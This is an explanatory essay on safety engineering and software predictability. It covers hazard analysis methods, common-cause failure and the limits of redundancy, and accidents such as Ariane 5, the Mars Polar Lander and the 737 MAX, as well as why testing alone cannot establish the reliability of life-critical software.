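# Software complexity, learned components and predictability in safety engineering

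## What makes an engineered system predictable, and how were hazards managed before software?

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping machines, plants and vehicles from killing or injuring people or destroying property. Before a system goes into use, safety engineers try to work out how it could cause harm, then change the design so that such harm is impossible or very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace the concern back nearly 4,000 years to the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. Early constructions could fall down, break up or catch fire, and builders relied on strength and a growing understanding of stress to prevent this. Steam engines and railways brought new hazards, which led to active safeguards such as signalling rules. In the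 mid-twentieth century, missile, aircraft and chemical engineers developed formal methods for finding hazards in systems made of pipes, valves, relays and wires. These systems were predictable in a way that software and machine learning have since made harder to achieve.

### The basic terms

A steel tank of compressed air can introduce the vocabulary. A compressor fills the tank, and a pressure switch stops the compressor at 8 bar. If the switch fails and the pressure keeps rising, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 10 bar and lets air out. The maker rates the tank's wall for 12 bar.

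A *loss* is an outcome that the stakeholders want to prevent, here the death of a bystander or the destruction of the workshop. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its environment. The tank at 15 bar is in a hazardous state even if it holds, and even if it bursts in an empty building. Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), describes the aim of safety engineering as keeping the system out of hazardous states. This aim is practical because the designer of a tank has some control over its pressure but none over who walks past it.

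A *failure* occurs when a component or system does not behave as specified or expected. The relief valve that stays shut at 11 bar has failed. A *fault* is the cause of a failure, such as corrosion on the valve stem or a spring that the designer made too stiff. Usage varies, however. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, counts as a fault any component state that is wrong for the moment, even if the component worked as it should. Its example is a drawbridge that rises because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time, which is a fault under this definition even though the bridge has not failed.

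*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military programmes, defines *risk* as the combination of how bad a loss would be and how probable it is. A *requirement* states what a system or component must do or must never do, but not how to achieve this. For example, either a relief valve or a compressor too weak to reach 12 bar would satisfy the requirement "the pressure in the tank must never exceed 12 bar".

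### What predictability means

In safety engineering, a system is predictable if engineers can list the states that matter and bound how often the dangerous ones occur. They can do this even though they cannot predict what day a relief valve will stick.

To list a system's states, an engineer first has to divide it into parts. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, define a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". By "deterministic" they mean little more than identifiable. The analyst has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. If the goal is a probability, they advise a level of detail at which failure data exist for the components. Suppose the owner of the air tank fits a second relief valve. The parts that matter are now the switch and the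 two valves. If each either works or does not, the tank has eight possible conditions, few enough for an engineer to write on a card. The pressure passes 12 bar in only one of them, when none of the three parts works.

The bound comes from experience with the parts. Valves of one type wear and corrode in much the same way, so a record of how often they have stuck is a fair guide to how often they will stick next year. This is true only while conditions stay the same, so a record from dry workshops is of little use on an oil platform.

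### The order of mitigations

Once engineers have found a hazard, they usually prefer to eliminate it, because safety then does not depend on equipment working or people staying alert. If they cannot, they try to make it less likely, then to control it when it arises, and as a last resort to limit the damage. For the tank, engineers might eliminate the hazard by using electric tools that need no compressed air. A more reliable pressure switch would make excess pressure less likely. The relief valve controls the pressure once it starts to climb, and a blast wall limits the damage if the valve does not open.

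The Department of Defense divides the order somewhat differently, into five kinds of measure, from most to least effective: a design without the hazard, a design change that lowers the risk, engineered safety devices, warning devices, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Its standard reserves the probability level "Eliminated" for hazards that are no longer present, so a hazard cannot reach that level through training or warnings. Where a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone. The standard rates a potentially fatal mishap as a medium risk even when its odds are below one in a million, a level it calls "Improbable".

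Distance from the hazard is the last line of defence and the easiest to neglect. Leveson lists trailers that stood too close to a unit handling highly hazardous material among the causes of the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. Placing them farther away would have cost little, and the protection would not have depended on any valve working.

Mitigations can introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, designers who cannot remove the fuel and the sources of ignition add a suppression system, and then have to ask what happens when that system fails. Designers therefore repeat hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards and their causes, several times as the design changes.

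### Three methods of hazard analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which American military engineers introduced in the late 1940s, works forwards from the parts. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail, called its failure modes, and traces the effect of each on the system. The relief valve might fail to open, open too early, or fail to close again. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with two valves in parallel. In each of two phases of operation, at least one valve must open and both must close again. The chance that a valve does not open is 1 in 10,000 per phase, and the chance that it does not close is 2 in 10,000. If one valve stays shut, the other can still open, so the system works. But a single valve that stays open fails the system, and this can happen with either valve in either phase, so the probability of system failure is about 8 in 10,000. Adding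 the second valve protects against a failure to open but doubles the opportunities for a failure to close. Listing the failure modes separately helps analysts notice such effects. FMEA handles combinations of failures poorly, because it takes failures one at a time.

*Fault tree analysis* works backwards from a single undesired event, the "top event". The analyst identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, down to basic events for which failure data exist. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate passes an event upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. Boeing dates the technique to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, while Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, with A. Mearns, and puts it around 1961. Both connect it with the Minuteman nuclear missile. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that three trees, for inadvertent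 programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch, were enough for an overview of the whole missile system. Needing so few trees is a large part of the method's appeal. People agree more readily on the few outcomes that must not happen than on what counts as a successful missile.

*Hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) came out of the British chemical industry in the 1960s. A team goes through the design section by section and applies a fixed set of guide words to what should happen there, which produces deviations such as no flow, more pressure, less heat and reverse flow. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. Considering "more pressure" in the air tank leads the team to the stuck switch, and also to a fire under the tank, which is not on any list of the tank's components. Bloomfield and Rushby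 describe similar questions for a control system, where the team asks what might happen if an output is late, wrong or absent. The guide words only prompt the team's thinking, so the quality of a study depends on the people taking part.

FMEA and fault trees both rest on the assumption, which Leveson makes explicit, that accidents start with component failures, including human errors, and so can be prevented by preventing those failures. This is nearly true for a tank with a switch and a valve. It is less true where every part works as its designer intended but the combination is still dangerous. Software made accidents of this kind much more common. Fault trees can in principle include them, since analysts may enter design mistakes and mistimed commands as well as breakages, but only if someone thinks of them. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a tree covers only the faults its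 analyst judges realistic.

Experts disagree about how far to trust the resulting numbers. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of bringing astronauts safely back from the Moon that NASA turned away from such estimates until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They regard this as a mistake, and credit fault trees with exposing weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed. Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, is far more critical of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines many fault trees into sequences of events. She cites two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude, and adds that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing that it could not happen. Those accidents are weaker evidence than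 they seem, because an accident investigator does not see the systems whose assessments were right. The variation in results is stronger evidence against the numbers, and suggests that fault trees are better for finding weaknesses in a design than for estimating the absolute frequency of a rare disaster.

### A worked fault tree, and the limits of redundancy

The air tank with two relief valves gives a small tree. Its top event is "pressure exceeds 12 bar".

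- **Pressure exceeds 12 bar** (AND)
  - The switch sticks and the compressor runs on
  - Neither relief valve opens (OR)
    - The valves stick for separate reasons (AND)
      - Valve A sticks
      - Valve B sticks
    - A single shared cause holds both valves shut

The two valves are *redundant*: either one can do the job alone. Suppose that each of them fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the valve has to open. If the failures are independent, so that one valve's sticking tells nothing about the other, the probabilities multiply:

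0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Two mediocre valves appear to make one superb safeguard. Now suppose that 5% of valve failures have a cause that affects both valves. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the shared fraction is known as β (beta). The probability that neither valve opens then has two parts:

- shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

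The sum is about 5 in 100,000, about fifty times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If the switch sticks once in ten years, a single tank exceeds its limit about once in ten million years assuming independence, and about once in 200,000 years with the shared cause included. Across 10,000 such tanks, those rates amount to about one event every thousand years and one every twenty years.

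Analysts can see the same weakness in the structure of the tree before doing any arithmetic. They look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. Without a shared cause, the tree has one such set, made up of the switch, valve A and valve B. The shared cause adds a set with only two members. If a set had a single member, one breakage or human error would be enough to bring about the top event, and analysts generally look for those sets first.

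Adding a third identical valve makes the separate-causes term negligible, but if the shared cause holds all three valves shut, the total falls by less than 2%. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail once in 1,000 times, and 1% of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause raises the probability that all three fail from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their examples of shared causes are a material flaw common to a whole batch, vibration or moisture that affects every unit, valves that a maintenance crew leaves in the wrong position, and check valves installed backwards and never tested afterwards.

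Engineers lower β through diversity. They buy the valves from different makers, or pair a relief valve with a safeguard that works on another principle, and they send different people to service them. But some causes can still disable very different devices at once. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas release killed thousands of people in 1984, had many layers of protection. Leveson describes how poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and the refrigeration was off. A β estimated from valve records would not have included the effect of management saving money on several safeguards at once.

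### Components that learn

Somebody designed every part of the air tank to behave as it does, and an engineer can explain why the spring gives way at 10 bar. A *learned component* instead gets its behaviour from examples. Suppose the owner wants a camera to read the tank's old dial gauge. Rather than write rules for finding the needle, developers collect thousands of photographs of gauges, each with the correct reading attached. They feed these *training data* to a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A training procedure measures the error on each batch of photographs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this until the readings are mostly right. The finished weights determine what the component does, but a person who inspects them will not find a rule about needles. Bloomfield and Rushby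 describe such systems as the product of experiment over a limited, if large, set of examples, and as opaque to detailed understanding. Developers can measure how often the network is right. On photographs not used in training, it might read the gauge correctly 99 times in 100. This figure resembles the valve's one failure in 1,000 demands, but the valve sticks because of corrosion or a bad spring, which an inspector can look for. There may be no comparable account of which photographs the network misreads, or of whether glare, a cracked glass or a new model of gauge would make errors common.

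## Why does software make a system harder to predict?

Ordinary software, which programmers write line by line, is much easier to inspect than a neural network, but even it removes much of what made the air tank predictable. Suppose the owner replaces the pressure switch with a small computer that reads an electronic gauge and starts or stops the compressor. The computer can do things the switch could not, such as running the compressor when electricity is cheap or sending an alarm to the owner's phone. It can also fail in ways that engineers cannot predict from records of burnt contacts or weak springs.

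### Design errors instead of wear

A switch sticks because a part has worn or corroded, but a program, as Leveson points out, does not wear out. When a program fails, it usually keeps running and carries out instructions that turn out to be unsafe, often to the surprise of the people who wrote them. Every copy is identical, and the same inputs and stored data normally produce the same output. So when a program does something dangerous, the error has usually been in the design since delivery, and a new situation has exposed it.

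Failure rates are much harder to use for software than for physical parts. A valve's rate of one failure in 1,000 demands comes from many valves ageing in similar ways, whereas a program's rate depends on how often its users supply inputs that expose an error. Engineers can estimate this rate, but the estimate holds for one program in one pattern of use and may be worthless when the program moves to another machine.

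Some software errors resemble wear. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to a third of a second. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, but such cases are unusual. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), written for NASA, covers 47 incidents since 1962. The software produced wrong output in 41 of them and stopped producing output in the other six. A restart would have fixed only one of those 41, the Patriot failure.

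The distinction matters because a simple timer can detect a computer that has gone silent, but a wrong command may look just like a right one. Prokop's percentages are based on a collection of notable incidents classified with hindsight. That collection is less likely to include computer crashes that a backup covered without trouble.

### Jumps and combinations

If a relief valve stays shut at 9 bar and is open at 11 bar, an engineer can be fairly sure that it starts to open somewhere in between. Much of engineering relies on this kind of interpolation. Physical parts can also change behaviour abruptly, as when a column buckles under slightly more weight than it held before, but such changes are few, and engineers know from the theory of structures where to look for them.

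In software, a jump can occur anywhere. Suppose the tank's computer stores the pressure as a whole number from 0 to 255, with each step standing for 0.04 bar. The largest number stands for 10.2 bar, well above the 8 bar at which the compressor should stop. Tests at 2, 5, 8 and 10 bar all give the right result. But if the relief valve sticks and the pressure rises one step above 10.2 bar, the count passes 255 and, in many programs, starts again from 0. The computer then registers an empty tank, so a rise of 0.04 bar makes it switch the compressor on when the pressure is already too high.

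A tester could try all of 256 values, but combinations of conditions can be too numerous to test. The tank with its switch and two valves had eight cases. A program whose behaviour depends on 30 true-or-false conditions has 2³⁰, or about a billion, which take about 12 days to run at 1,000 tests a second. With 60 conditions there are 2⁶⁰ cases, which take more than 36 million years at the same rate. Real programs also respond to the order and timing of events, which multiplies the number of cases further.

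Most of these cases are harmless. Testers group the ones that a program should handle alike, then try a few from each group. This is sensible, but it assumes that the program does handle them alike, which is false if a hidden jump separates cases in the same group.

### Shared software and the loss of Ariane 5

Software also connects parts that used to be separate. The old tank had one wire for the compressor and could have had a separate one for an alarm bell. If one computer now does both jobs, a fault in the alarm routine can delay the command to stop the compressor. According to an article in NASA's magazine for its engineers (NASA, 2013), spacecraft software was once a subsystem with few connections to the rest of the craft, but it now touches or directly controls virtually every part.

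Redundancy is the safety measure that software weakens most, because two computers running the same program will produce the same error on the same input. In the terms used for the two-valve fault tree, β for design errors is close to 100%.

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software in the two identical units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Most of the software came from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had been useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.

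The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format. The standby unit shut down, and the active one did the same within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung as far as they could go.

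Each of the decisions behind this was defensible on its own. The programmers had protected four of seven such numbers against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to reduce the processor's workload, because they believed those values could not grow large enough to overflow, which was true on Ariane 4. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the other unit is then probably healthy. But the specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the units on that trajectory before the flight.

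Having different teams write the two programs would help, but less than one might hope. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program from separate programmers and ran a million test cases on each. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their errors had been independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and teams working from the same specification also copy its mistakes into their programs.

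### Requirements and coding errors

A coding error makes a program depart from its specification, while a flawed requirement is a mistake in the specification itself. Suppose the tank's specification requires the compressor to run whenever the gauge reads below 6 bar, and nobody has considered that a gauge with a loose wire reads zero. If the wire comes loose, a program with no coding errors will pump air into the tank until something else stops it.

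Leveson argues that most software-related losses happen because the developers held wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system, or did not provide for some state that the system or its surroundings could enter. If so, the usual response to dangerous software does not address the main cause. Many safety standards demand stricter coding and checking for more critical functions. This brings the program closer to its specification, which does not help when the specification is unsafe. By 1996 Tony Hoare, a pioneer of mathematical proofs that programs are correct, had come to a similar view, saying that the failures of large critical programs had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management.

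A classic study, *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), examined errors that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake led to it, and what weakness in the development process made that mistake likely.

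In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), a function was present but behaved wrongly. Others were wrong limits or conditions, missing operations (such as a check that incoming data were plausible), and mismatches with other parts of the craft. The mismatches came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The other kinds of error arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing.

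Leveson cites Lutz's work to support the claim about losses, but it supports a narrower claim. None of these errors caused an accident. Earlier tests of individual modules had probably removed many plain coding mistakes before Lutz's sample began. And a large share of the errors, even if a misunderstanding lay behind them, were departures from what the software was supposed to do rather than correct implementations of a bad specification.

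Later spacecraft data show the same pattern in different proportions. In one review, NASA engineers traced most of 130 software problems to a poor understanding of the requirements or design of a function or interface. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, used a stricter count. They studied 463 problem reports from testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 critical ones from seven spacecraft in flight. Of the 218 test reports that concerned the flight software, 46 came from missing or incomplete requirements that engineers then met by changing the software. In flight, the figure was 11 of 44. In one of those 11, no requirement covered what happened when a cloud of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, so that it could not easily determine its position.

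So the word "most" is well supported if it covers every misunderstanding of what the software should do. If it covers only unwritten requirements, the share in Lutz and Mikulski's data is about a fifth to a quarter. Either way, these are the errors least likely to be found by checking a program against its specification.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and it never made contact again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early. The review board had little doubt about this, although other causes remain possible because the lander sent no data during its descent.

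Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, at which point the software was to stop the engines. The legs unfolded while the craft was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software was supposed to ignore the sensors until the last part of the descent, but it read them earlier and stored the false signal. When it began to use the touchdown data, 40 metres above the ground, it treated the stored signal as a landing and cut the engines. The craft would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

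Leveson has often presented the lander as an accident in which the legs and the software both met their requirements. JPL's account is less clear-cut, because in it the software did not behave as intended. But nobody had required the programmers to clear a false signal from the legs before the sensors came into use. The people who knew how the legs behaved and the people who wrote the software each knew only part of the problem.

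The error was foreseeable. After losing another Mars spacecraft in September, JPL had gathered more than 50 senior experts to build a fault tree for the landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. A test of the legs before launch could have shown the problem, but according to Spaceflight Now, a design mistake had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In January 2000, the sensors on a similar lander tripped in four of five tests.

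JPL also describes a project with about half the budget of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder, where many staff worked 60 hours a week and one person often covered a key technical area. This left people little time to ask how one team's part might affect another's.

### Operators who supervise

Software also changed the work of operators. They used to turn valves and read gauges, following a procedure. Now, as Leveson describes, they mostly watch automated controllers and step in when something looks wrong. This is harder because they have to know both what the machine is doing and what the software is directing it to do, and mistakes often result from misunderstanding the system's current state. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine tasks through which operators kept up their skills, but leaves them the rare emergencies in which they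 need those skills most.

Software can cause this confusion even when it works correctly. In one test that Lutz and Mikulski describe, a tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected the system to reject them. Instead, the unit carried them out when it restarted, as its specification required. Engineers closed 26 such reports from the rovers' testing without changing anything, although the same misunderstanding could have recurred in flight.

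Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in such conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the first crash, Lion Air 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control.

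Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had expected them to recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds, so it had considered a single sensor acceptable. Its simulator trials had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other warnings a broken sensor triggers. In the real cockpit, the control column shook and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing's assumption was plausible, since another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. But pilot response is a weak safeguard against the failure of one sensor if it works only for some crews. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot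 overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

### Changes after release

Engineers can change a program without rebuilding hardware, so software often has to make up for problems elsewhere. NASA notes that software is usually the only thing engineers can still fix in the last stages of building a spacecraft. After launch, there is rarely an alternative. Lutz and Mikulski found 11 software changes made in flight, four of which compensated for worn or broken hardware, such as a damaged solar array.

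After each software change, engineers have to re-examine conclusions from earlier analysis. A new spring in a relief valve affects the valve and perhaps the pipe next to it, but a new line in a large program can affect any part that shares its memory, data or processor time. Testers can repeat the old tests, but those tests reflect what people worried about before the change. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased the maximum tail movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which made safety depend much more on the assumption that pilots would cope.

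A software correction can lead to the loss of a spacecraft. In 2006 engineers sent an update to Mars Global Surveyor, which had been orbiting Mars for nine years, to remove a small inconsistency between its two computers. Part of the data went to the wrong place in memory. Five months later a solar panel jammed against its stop. The craft then turned and exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and NASA lost contact.

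Instead of changing the program, engineers could give operators a new procedure, such as never sending two streams of data at once. Lutz and Mikulski advise against this where a mistake would have severe consequences, because several of the anomalies they studied arose when people had not followed a procedure. Unchanged software can also fail when the system around it changes, as it did on Ariane 5, where an old routine was reused in a new rocket. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, and recommends recording a design's assumptions so that people notice when one stops being true.

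### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out, which indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

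Perrow's argument depends on two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see or understand. It has *tight coupling* if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department seldom causes another to fail. Nuclear plants have both properties. In such a system, small failures will at some point combine in an unforeseen way, and the effects will spread faster than people can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

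Perrow argued that better management cannot solve this, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because one person's improvisation may cause something worse elsewhere. Extra safety devices add parts and therefore new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

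A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied with examples of organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where serious accidents were far rarer than the dangers would suggest. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, encouraged people to report mistakes and had colleagues check one another's work. They also had a way to handle the conflict between central and local control. On a carrier, a strict hierarchy governs routine work, but when trouble starts, authority moves to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

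The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favour the Berkeley group, but it contained many close calls, some of them caused partly by safety measures, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. However, no accidental nuclear war had happened, so each side could still cite the record as support. More generally, a long safe period cannot refute Perrow's theory, because the theory does not predict when or how often accidents will happen.

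Leveson disagrees with both camps. In a 2009 article with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll, she argued that they confuse reliability with safety. A plant that shuts down at every doubt can be safe even though it is unreliable. A plant can also be reliable but unsafe, if every part dependably does something dangerous. Perrow treats complexity as a given, although designers can remove hazards or choose simpler arrangements. The Berkeley researchers put great trust in decisions by people on the spot, but decisions that each seem sensible to the person making them can combine to cause a disaster. Aircraft carriers are also an easy case in one respect, because a captain in peacetime can stop flying when conditions are bad.

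Leveson's objection to Perrow is persuasive for the three accidents described above. The Ariane 5 routine could have stopped at lift-off, the lander's software could have cleared its stored signal, and MCAS could have used two sensors from the start. All three remedies were inexpensive, and none required limiting what the machine could do. Perrow's point still has some force, because each remedy looks obvious only once someone has noticed the interaction, and every new function adds more interactions to notice. Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of controlling how the whole system behaves.

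## Why can testing alone not show that critical software is safe?

Testing can find errors in a program, but for the most critical software, using it to show that hardly any remain would take hundreds of thousands of years of running time. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that after a major software failure, the press and public first react by saying that the developers did not test enough. That criticism was fair for the Mars Polar Lander, since repeating one test of the legs would probably have exposed the error.

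### What a failure-free test shows

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). At a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, a program has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure, so a clean test of that length is weak evidence that the rate is lower. Its chance of running for 3,000 hours without failure is 5%. Engineers who see no failure in 3,000 hours can therefore rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours or higher with 95% confidence, meaning that a program with such a rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

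The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean test to 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for a safety system that acts only on demand, if T is the number of demands instead of hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the number of failure-free demands needed as about 4,600 for a failure probability of one in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Testers put the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England through about 46,000 demands.

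Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the usual target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, supporting that target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of testing with one copy or more than three centuries with a thousand copies running in parallel.

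A weaker standard of proof does not help much. If a program has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even this level of confidence over a billion hours would require a test lasting around 115,000 years.

All these figures hold only if testers draw inputs at random from the mix the program will receive in service and can reliably tell whether each output is right. The conditions of use must also stay the same. They changed when engineers reused Ariane 4's alignment routine in Ariane 5.

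### Butler and Finelli's calculation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the ways one might hope to get around this arithmetic. In their model, a program runs K times an hour, and each run has the same small probability p of producing a wrong output. The only randomness is in the inputs, which come from the outside world. The probability of at least one wrong output in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − exp(−Kpt). This is the earlier formula with λ equal to Kp.

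Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. They then asked how long testers should expect to wait for one failure, since measuring the rate directly requires observing at least one.

| Units on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
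| 10,000 | 114 years |

Systems that receive inputs rarely are an exception if testers can run them much faster than real time. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. This is partly why testing is more useful for a reactor's shutdown system, which has to act only occasionally, than for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

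*Reliability growth models* fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate during debugging and extend it into the future. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first bugs. On the fitted curve, each further correction divides that probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target requires a probability of about three in a million billion, which the program would reach after 23 corrections. But the 23rd bug would show up only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic, because they assume that a curve fitted to failures that are easy to observe still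 holds for failures too rare to observe.

The same diminishing returns appear in Littlewood's data. After 40 failures of a command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the predicted time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them improves the program less. In records from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of use. Programmers can also introduce a new fault while correcting an old one. For critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free hours since the last change.

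### Separately written programs

Redundancy also seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. In *N-version programming*, several programs do the same job and a majority vote decides the output. If three programs are each wrong once in a million runs and their failures are independent, the vote is wrong only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could then check each program separately with a feasible number of tests and calculate the vote's failure rate from the results.

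Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in an experiment with 27 versions of a program, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and each was given a different set so that the screening would not remove shared errors. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

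Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 cases if the versions had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared errors, because they used a text that an earlier experiment had already cleared of ambiguities.

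Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. As quoted in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they called the programming process "casual", the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much diversity. They said their own study, which used a stricter process, had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had not tested whether failures were independent, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms and variables, which left its programmers less room to differ.

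The evidence favored Knight and Leveson. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor model of industrial software. But they had no measurements to show that a stricter process would make failures independent, and an analysis of the faults by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor changes in how people develop programs would make little difference.

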